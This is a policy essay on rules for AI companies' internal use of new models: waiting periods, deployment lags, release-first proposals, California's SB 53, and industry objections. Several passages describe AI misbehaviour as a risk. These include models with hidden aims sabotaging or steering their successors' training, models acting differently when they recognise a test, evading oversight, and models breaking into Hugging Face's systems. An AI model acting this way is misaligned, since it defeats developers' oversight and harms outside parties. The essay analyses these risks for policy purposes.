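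| 3.6 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 9.0 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A single wait can set a company's research back by nearly the length of the wait, but never by more. Today the setback is very small, because a new model adds only a little to a pace that people still largely set. It would be much larger if each new model transformed the research, which is the situation that Amodei worries about. He has compared the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The arithmetic supports the comparison up to a point, because the setback grows as models speed up research more, but it is always limited by the length of the wait.

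Waits also add up over successive models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that Anthropic was six generations away from a model it could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and he found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes no progress during the waits, which he calls optimistic. At paces of 1.8 and 2.0, six generations would be delayed by about 8 days in total.

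Forecasts that allow research to speed up fall between these figures. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model predicts a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

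Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same project's model through to superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. A rough calculation makes the first figure more plausible. If each new model doubled the pace of research, a 60-day wait would add 30 days of delay per generation, or 120 days over four generations.

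These forecasts probably overstate the proposal's benefit. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law that applied only to "significantly" more capable models would exempt small improvements, which add up. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before the critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that, and the calculations are consistent with their conclusion.

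A nine-month lag is a heavier restriction because it is permanent. In December 2026, a company following it could use only models that had finished training by early March, which for Anthropic probably means Opus 4.6. If that model supported a pace of 1.5 and the newest one a pace of 2.0, research would run a quarter slower, and would stay that way for as long as the newest model was that far ahead. The AI Futures Project wants the lag partly because it would delay the point when companies give their research to a model that is able to sabotage it, or to shape the next model's goals to suit its own.

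Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on capability research as about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has little effect until newer models are much better than older ones, after which it may matter more. Lifland and Dean would combine the two if that were politically feasible, and otherwise push for whichever was more likely to be adopted.

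### How long testing takes

A delay is meant both to slow research and to give testers time. The time testers need sets its minimum length, whatever its effect on the pace of research. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of them on active evaluation.

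Anthropic's trial gives testers two weeks, half of the 20 business days the Code recommends. Reuters reported Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, and two weeks is a great improvement on the 24 hours of restricted use that Mythos Preview got. But the results of a three-week test would still arrive after researchers had begun using the model. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would leave time for a full evaluation and some repairs.

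Wang expects the time needed for testing to increase. Some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works for a long time or remembers earlier sessions, and a short test is likely to miss them. This is her main reason for letting the wait grow beyond 10 days.

### Anthropic's delay to its next training run

On the day it announced the 14-day trial, Anthropic said that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. According to Parekh, the company is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment,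 security and safeguards.

Anthropic has postponed the start of one training run by six weeks, three times as long as a 14-day waiting period. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have, and better methods they find in December can go into the run in January. A waiting period that stayed in force would instead repeatedly keep the newest model from researchers, at a time when each new model matters more than the last.

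The figure counts only lost time, so it is also a poor summary of what the postponement is worth. Postponing the run delays the point at which there is a new model to steal, and the company can use the interval to improve its security. A waiting period after training does nothing about theft, which METR considers a danger of merely storing a powerful model, because the finished weights sit on the company's computers throughout. Delay also puts Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. Parekh notes Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

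### Deciding what the rule covers

Anthropic's trial and Amodei's draft law both need someone to decide which work counts as improving future models. Making training code run faster plainly counts. It is less clear whether a tool that sorts experiment results does, or an interpretability project, meant to show how a model computes, that also finds a way to train it more cheaply. Anthropic's wording depends on what the research is "aimed at", so the company would be judging its own intentions. Staff could also have the new model write practice problems for its successor's reinforcement learning (RL), and someone would have to decide whether that is research.

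Wang avoids most of this by blocking everything except safety testing. If an auditor finds the new model fixing bugs in the payroll system, that is a violation regardless of what the system is for. But the whole company loses the model during the wait, including people whose work has nothing to do with AI research. That seems reasonable for 10 days, but a 90-day wait would create considerable pressure to find exceptions.

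Exempting safety work raises a similar difficulty. It seems clearly right to let researchers study a model before others rely on it, and Wang's exception for safety testing does that. Anthropic's broader exemption for safety and security work also lets the new model help with alignment research, which presumably includes designing its successor's alignment training. A model with hidden aims could most easily pass them on while doing that job. A narrower exemption would let staff study the new model in safety research but not yet use it to do the research.

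In a separate proposal to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety, Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to police the boundary between safety work and other work. They would require companies to publish all the code and results from that share, with few exceptions, rather than have auditors judge whether each project is really about safety. A company would be unlikely to hide a valuable training method in work that its rivals can read. The same requirement could apply to safety work done with a new model during its wait, although publishing some security work would help attackers.

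When the waiting period starts matters as much as the exemptions. Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, but its staff began using Mythos Preview while training continued. Read literally, the commitment doesn't cover checkpoints that researchers use before training ends. Wang's rule does, because every checkpoint has its own hash and waiting period. Under that rule, staff at the hypothetical developer from the reassessment rule would always work with a checkpoint at least 10 days old. They would get the day 50 checkpoint, the first that could reliably write exploits, on day 60. A two-week assessment that began on day 50 would end on day 64, so the wait would have to be at least 14 days for the warning to come first.

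A company could also try to stay outside the rule by improving its models in small steps. To prevent this, Wang compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait. If the limit were 3 points on a general index and each model gained one point, the third model after a wait would be covered, whereas none would be if each were compared with its immediate predecessor. She would also penalize developers who wrongly declare a model exempt, and set a minimum capability level so that the rule does not cover harmless models.

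Wang considered also forbidding the developer to continue training until the wait was over, but decided against it for two reasons. If every checkpoint sent for testing halted training, developers would send fewer of them, and testers would see less of how the model changed. Researchers would also keep having ideas during the halt and apply them all at once afterwards, producing a larger jump in capability than if training had continued. The drawback of her choice is that the model in training becomes increasingly more capable than the one staff may use. By day 60 in the example, the developer holds weights that nobody outside the testing team has worked with, and they are as easy to steal as any others.

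A required delay needs some exception for emergencies. In Wang's example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early, only for that incident, and the legislature or a standards body would confirm or revoke the decision within a set number of days. An older proposal has a much wider exception. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, but the commitment would no longer apply if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Most companies can think of a competitor they would describe that way, so the exception would need a strict standard for what counts as "demonstrably" less cautious.

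### Whether the public should have the model first

Patel argues for public release first because he considers building the next model the most dangerous job a company can give an AI. If a model's safeguards are too weak for the public, he says, they are also too weak for that job. He compares current practice to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the argument as taking the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one.

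Patel also claims that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. This seems wrong, or at least too strong. Much of the work before a release is meant to stop strangers from talking the model into helping with a weapon. An obedient model with no aims of its own might fail that test and still be a trustworthy research assistant for a few hundred vetted employees. A model with hidden aims might refuse every dangerous request from the public and sabotage the training of its successor. Public release would catch the first model, but the second is the one that makes internal research dangerous. Patel's claim is more plausible for monitoring, which matters in both cases. A company that cannot tell when its model is helping a customer build a weapon has little reason to trust its monitors to notice a subtle change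 to the next model's training data.

Public release shows how a model behaves with a very large number of people who want different things from it. AI Futures Notes expects public use to show a model's true capabilities and to let more people work on defences and safety research. It doubts that giving access to selected partners achieves much of this. The curl maintainers are a partial counterexample, since their meagre results with Mythos Preview told the public something useful about its limits without a general release, though they were looking at only one program. Millions of users would also find failures that nobody had thought to test for, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test has more trouble recognising one among ordinary requests.

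Public use would reveal much less about how a model behaves as an AI researcher, which is the activity the rule is meant to make safe. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals cannot use them while American companies wait. If they did, ninety days of public use would produce no evidence about that behavior. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable had been out. The public would then be testing Fable, which has extra safeguards, while researchers used Mythos without them.

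Public release also allows misuse, which weighs against these gains. AI Futures Notes describes the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos as quite low, but accepts that later models may present a real trade-off. It distinguishes the dangers of biology from those of hacking. Biology probably favours the attacker more than hacking does, but a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology without doing much harm to defenders, whereas a model that refuses to discuss software flaws is useless to the people repairing them. A release rule would therefore need stronger filters for biology and could tolerate looser ones for hacking. Companies would also have a new reason to rush their work on filters, because every week spent on it would delay their own research by a week.

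Public release also lets competitors copy a model and use it for their own AI research, and AI Futures Notes considers the help to rivals' research plausibly the biggest drawback of release. A release-first rule would worsen this in one respect, because for 90 days the developer could not use the model to build a successor, while a competitor with a subscription could use it to build something else. Refusing machine-learning requests would limit this, but it would not stop a competitor from distilling a cheaper model from ordinary answers. A law could bind competitors too, by applying the wait to any frontier model, whoever made it. AI Futures Notes still tentatively favors release, and for models nearly able to automate AI research, it thinks the best policy would be to release them before using them in-house for that research.

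Brinton makes a more modest case for requiring release first. He does not expect the rule to slow development enough by itself, but he thinks it is clear and would let companies keep their revenue and outsiders see what is happening. He estimates that the gap at Anthropic averaged about 5 points, so under the rule its researchers would have been working with models roughly two months behind the best ones. By the arithmetic above, they would have lost little unless the newest model was a large jump.

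Supporters of the rule have paid little attention to its effect on existing legal duties. Most duties on a new model begin at release, so requiring release first would make them apply before the model could help build another. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report would both be due by then, without any change to either law. The rule would cover only AI research, so staff could still use the model for other work before release. It would also still be unclear whether a checkpoint that gained new abilities from RL after release counted as a new model.

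Under the 14-day trial, Anthropic's researchers can start using a new model two weeks after training, even during the company's current pause on general release. Patel's rule or Brinton's would have stopped this research use too, and the company would have had to finish its filters before getting any further help from the model. Under either rule, a government that blocked a release, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June, could also keep the model from the company's own researchers without any new power.

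## Objections to regulating internal use, and the replies

Proposals to delay internal use have drawn the loudest criticism, but most of the objections would also apply to a simple reporting duty. Some come from industry and some from people who want stricter rules. How strong they are depends on whether companies must send an office a summary every three months or stop work when an official tells them to.

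### Research that reaches no outsider

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies train on, told the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on September 15, 2026, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Amodei had argued for slowing down on the same stage earlier that day. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem. He thinks companies can manage the risks with enough testing and should not release a product they have not verified (정, 2026, *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) adds that he thinks existing product liability law is enough to punish a company that sells a defective product.

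One objection to regulating internal use rests on the respectable principle that what a company's engineers try on their own computers is mostly the company's business until it offers something to other people. Other software companies don't have to tell the government which tools their programmers use. Requiring prior approval also hurts research, because researchers often can't say in advance what they will find.

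Kwon and Casper reply that internal models don't fit product law's assumptions that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers. A company can use an internal model while still training it, and the model's work shapes the products the company sells later. Sometimes the effects on outsiders are more direct. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product.

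Huang's defenders could answer that Hugging Face can sue, since negligence law protects people who never bought anything. Amodei wants to keep that protection and would not let a company escape liability by complying with an AI law, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it isn't enough, because a company's incentives under liability "do not line up" with safety.

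Liability alone can give a company too little incentive to prevent a very large accident, partly because the company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $300 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident that would do $3 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only $300 billion, which makes its own expected loss $300 million, and a purely selfish management would spend no more than that. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and OpenAI itself was slow to connect the Hugging Face attack to its models.

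Other fields regulate work long before a sale. In the United States, a drug company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan and safety data, then wait 30 days before giving a new drug to its first volunteers. Kwon and Casper use this as a precedent for early oversight. It also supports Huang's side, because a chemist can make the drug and test it on cells without asking the FDA, and the duty begins only when the research first puts someone else at risk.

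The rules on dangerous germs are a closer match. A US laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria has to register with the federal government, accept inspections and let the FBI check its staff, even if it never sells anything. Congress extended these rules to mere possession in 2002, after anthrax spores mailed to politicians and journalists killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, so the danger came from inside a research institution. The comparison fails on one important point, because officials can list the dangerous germs by name and the effects of anthrax are well known, whereas a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

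*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that rules on internal deployment are common for high-risk new technologies. That is true of the examples here, but each rule covers a narrow class of hazards. Huang's principle is therefore still a good reason to exempt weak models and ordinary experiments, but a poor reason to exempt a model that can break into other companies' computers.

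### What a report could give away

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to parts of SB 53 in a joint letter before it passed in 2025. The trade groups called quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. "Without ironclad safeguards," they wrote, the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the letter.

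The worry is reasonable, because an office that collects summaries from every leading developer becomes an attractive target. A thief might learn from a good summary which unreleased model is worth stealing and which safeguards its developer is worried about. Even METR, which favours more disclosure, grants that secrecy offers some protection.

Legislators addressed part of this concern in the final text. The summaries are exempt from the public-records law, the state must protect them from unauthorised access, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Developers may also redact trade secrets, security details and other sensitive material from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The trade bodies objected even to this, because they thought it would be better not to require sensitive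 information at all than to make companies justify each redaction.

Opponents also cited a passage from the California report as a warning against this level of disclosure, but the passage concerns what to tell the public and other companies. It recommends publishing general information about risks and handling specific vulnerabilities carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them. A confidential summary to one state office is consistent with that advice.

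Drug companies already give the FDA detailed information about unfinished products, and the agency keeps it confidential, but AI secrets are harder to protect. A rival that stole a drug company's file would still have to run its own trials, and patents would usually stop it from selling the drug. A rival that learned a better training method could use it in its next run within weeks, and the original developer would probably never find out.

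The risk from a leak therefore rises with the amount of detail a company must disclose. A two-page summary gives away little, but the federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code and weights, and a leak of those would expose the model itself. Embedded evaluators avoid much of this risk by reading sensitive material on the company's own equipment. The trade bodies' objection is a good argument for embedding evaluators, which is more intrusive than the quarterly summaries the trade bodies opposed.

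### The cost to small companies

Critics often object that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation and small ones can't. An assessment programme costing $3 million a year would take 0.015% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 30% at one with $10 million. When a leading developer asks for rules, critics suspect it of trying to shut out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this, calling it regulatory capture.

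Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 gives some support to critics who say such rules favour established developers. The company wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already follow, so compliance would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a newcomer. Anthropic said it supported the law because competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A rule may protect careful companies from careless rivals and also benefit the companies that helped to shape it.

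The objection that duties on internal use burden smaller developers is weak at present. SB 53 requires a framework and summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, covering basics such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, but the report need not address internal use.

The trade bodies criticised the law for regulating by company size. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and asked legislators to regulate the risk of the model instead. The California report also advises against thresholds that depend only on the developer's size. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he wrote that concentrating on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

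California's rules do leave a gap, because a developer with $400 million in revenue could use a very capable model in-house without telling the state anything about it. But closing the gap would bring small companies under the rules and revive the complaint about cost. A legislature could require little of small developers until their models reached a dangerous capability, and then hold them to the same rules as everyone else. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, so the state at least has a process for revisiting them.

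### Whether officials can judge a model

Even people who want stricter rules concede much of this objection. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would cap the risk each company may create, perhaps at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. They admit this system would take longer to prepare and would be more vulnerable to government incompetence or malice, because risk assessment is subjective. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

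Hiring specialists would not fully solve the problem. METR's specialists worked inside Anthropic for more than two months and still could not estimate the acceleration precisely. An official without technical expertise, working from a summary, would do worse. A bad judgement can hold up useful work or reassure the public about a model that doesn't deserve their trust.

Some duties require little judgement, though, such as checking whether a company has filed a hash or reported a model's training compute. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with simple measures, such as a minimum share of computing power that a company must devote to serving customers, then moving to risk assessments as the government learns how to do them.

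Governments can also buy expertise. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the FDA's reviews, and Amodei's outline would let an agency license outside organisations to test models. However, few people can do this work, and companies compete for them. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the group behind the California report, has gone to Anthropic.

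Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Parekh knows that precedent from two decades at Goldman Sachs. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, while nobody has an equivalent ratio for misalignment. Even with that advantage, examiners sometimes fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

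The objection is most serious for the power to block an internal training run. Parekh describes Amodei's proposals as "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a run without showing that the risk was imminent. The Commerce Department's sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows how a government can use a broad power over models. The defined administrative process that Amodei wants would help prevent officials from abusing such a power on purpose, but not from making mistakes because they don't understand the models. Until officials can evaluate models well, it would be safer to give them information and narrow powers than a general veto.

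### Hiding, relabelling and moving abroad

Rules on internal use also give companies a reason to arrange their work so that they have none to report. Kwon and Casper, who want internally used models regulated, worry that research exemptions have unclear boundaries and that companies often set their own thresholds.

The easiest way for a company to avoid rules on internal use is to call the use something else. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal commentary on SB 53, points out that the law does not define "internal use" and suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications of a model. That reading seems unlikely, because the law lists a model evading oversight among the risks of internal use, and a model can do that without being updated. But if lawyers can read the phrase that way, a company could misread it in good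 faith.

A law could classify an activity by what happens to the model's output rather than by what the company calls it. If an engineer asks a new checkpoint to fix a bug, compares the answer with a known solution and deletes it, that is a test. If the fix goes into the company's codebase, the model has done useful work, and the company's records will show it. This distinction would catch most use relabelled as testing, but it would miss the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during genuine testing. The rules on germs avoid this problem because they apply to anyone who keeps anthrax, for whatever purpose.

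Hiding capability is harder to prevent, since duties based on test scores or a company's own assessments give the company a reason to test less. Heavy penalties may make this worse. The trade bodies complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and that companies may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation. That might be fair for a missing web page, but Claude Mythos Preview spent less than 60 days in-house before its announcement. A developer could break the rules throughout a similar period of internal use and correct the paperwork afterwards.

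Better rules would require companies to test their models, not just report test results, and would add training compute as a second trigger because it is harder to understate. Employees and embedded evaluators could report a company that held back in testing. None of this would catch a company that deliberately but subtly failed to bring out a model's abilities, which outsiders may be unable to tell from an honest failure.

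Companies could realistically avoid some laws by operating abroad. Under one reading of the EU's rules, a company could avoid them by keeping an internal agent away from its staff in Dublin. Leaving the United States to avoid a federal law would be much harder, since a leading developer would have to move large data centres and thousands of employees, and the law could still apply to an American company overseas.

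Drug companies run trials in other countries. The FDA accepts the results if the trials meet its standards and it can check them, and companies cooperate because they want to sell the drug in America. A regulator would not have that leverage over an AI company that never intends to release its model, so it would need authority over the company itself.

### China and less careful companies

Huang told CBS News that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can but not release unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Croucher (2026) argues in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that once AI starts building AI, the country must not lose its lead. President Trump opposes stricter regulation. Amodei accepts part of the argument. In his November essay, he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly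 because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

If each model speeds up work on the next, a country that falls slightly behind now could be far behind later. American law wouldn't slow a Chinese lab, and a treaty would take years to negotiate. Rules limited to internal use would also regulate the activity that matters most in such a race.

Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil, and spies would have weaker models and methods to steal. Neither they nor their critics appear to have measured how large this effect is, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose a rule delays American progress by D days, and a fraction f of that delay passes through to China. The American lead then shrinks by

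D × (1 − f)

Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The lead over China would shrink by all 126 days if China were not delayed at all, or by 63 if China were delayed half as much. They estimated that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay, which would shrink the lead by 18 or 19 days if China were again delayed half as much. Reporting and testing duties that let staff keep working would cause much less delay.

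Amodei also wants to protect the US lead in other ways. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills on chips and export controls, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang has since told a Senate committee, on December 3, that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled and that Nvidia had complied with the controls. If smuggling is common, the lead is less secure than it would appear from the controls, and there is more to gain from enforcing them.

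Lifland thinks Amodei is too optimistic for a different reason. He expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Huang and Lifland agree that domestic limits can't solve the problem alone, but they draw opposite conclusions. The United States and China have already taken a modest step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

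The objection that waiting helps less careful companies applies better to voluntary promises than to laws. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days, its American rivals can use their newest models in the meantime, but they can't if a law makes everyone wait. Huxiu reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Dreamforce that it was dangerous for a company to make slowing down depend on its rivals doing the same. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

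Nuclear weapons are a better comparison here than drug trials, because a country that waits for good trial results doesn't risk losing a war. During the Cold War, the US government kept its weapons plants outside the licensing system for civilian reactors. It is still cleaning up Hanford, the site in Washington State that made much of its plutonium. Competition with a dangerous rival was a real reason to hurry, but much of the harm from hurrying happened in the United States.

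Supporters and opponents of regulating internal use should find it easiest to agree on security. A developer that races ahead loses its lead if it lets a foreign government copy its internal model. Requiring developers to protect unreleased weights and report their theft would help the United States compete, even if longer waiting periods would not.

### How thin the evidence is

Huang puts the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He has also suggested that AI companies' alarm about AI and hacking is partly a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is.

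Sceptics have arguments that don't depend on Huang, who sells chips to the companies concerned. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July to be low, and nobody is known to have died because of an internally deployed model. The most frightening scenarios depend on automated research that has not happened yet. In his SB 1047 veto message, written when there was less evidence, Governor Newsom insisted that rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

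Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting problem as an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may produce rules that are useless or hard to undo, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies produce the evidence that later laws will need. The California report argues against leaving this to the companies by pointing to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know far more about their products than anyone else does.

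The evidence has grown since the veto, as the incidents that Ziosi and colleagues list show. Hugging Face had nothing to sell by reporting the break-in, so the sales-pitch theory doesn't explain that case. Huang's estimate concerns a much larger disaster than the ones these laws cover, and a duty to report stolen weights can be worthwhile even if nobody expects the world to end by 2030. Weeks before giving his estimate of zero, Huang had also said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, which leaves that judgment to the companies.

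Other fields mostly waited for a disaster before tightening regulation. Congress gave the FDA much stronger powers over drug trials in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The scandal provided the evidence for a law that prevented many similar disasters. Waiting works for AI if people can recover from the first serious accident. Nobody can guarantee that if a model has been sabotaging its successors, though such a model has not been shown to exist.

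The reply that a rule would help gather evidence is reasonable only when the rule imposes little burden and somebody checks the results. If a lack of evidence always justified a rule to collect more, no finding could ever count against regulation. A duty to file summaries imposes little burden, but a 90-day ban on using a new model for research imposes a substantial one, and the case for it still rests largely on forecasts.

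California's yearly incident report need not cover the summaries on internal use, so the state has not arranged for anyone to check what they show. Legislators could fix this by asking for an anonymised account of the summaries and ending the duty on a set date unless they renewed it. If several years of assessments turned up nothing serious, Huang's side would then have evidence too.
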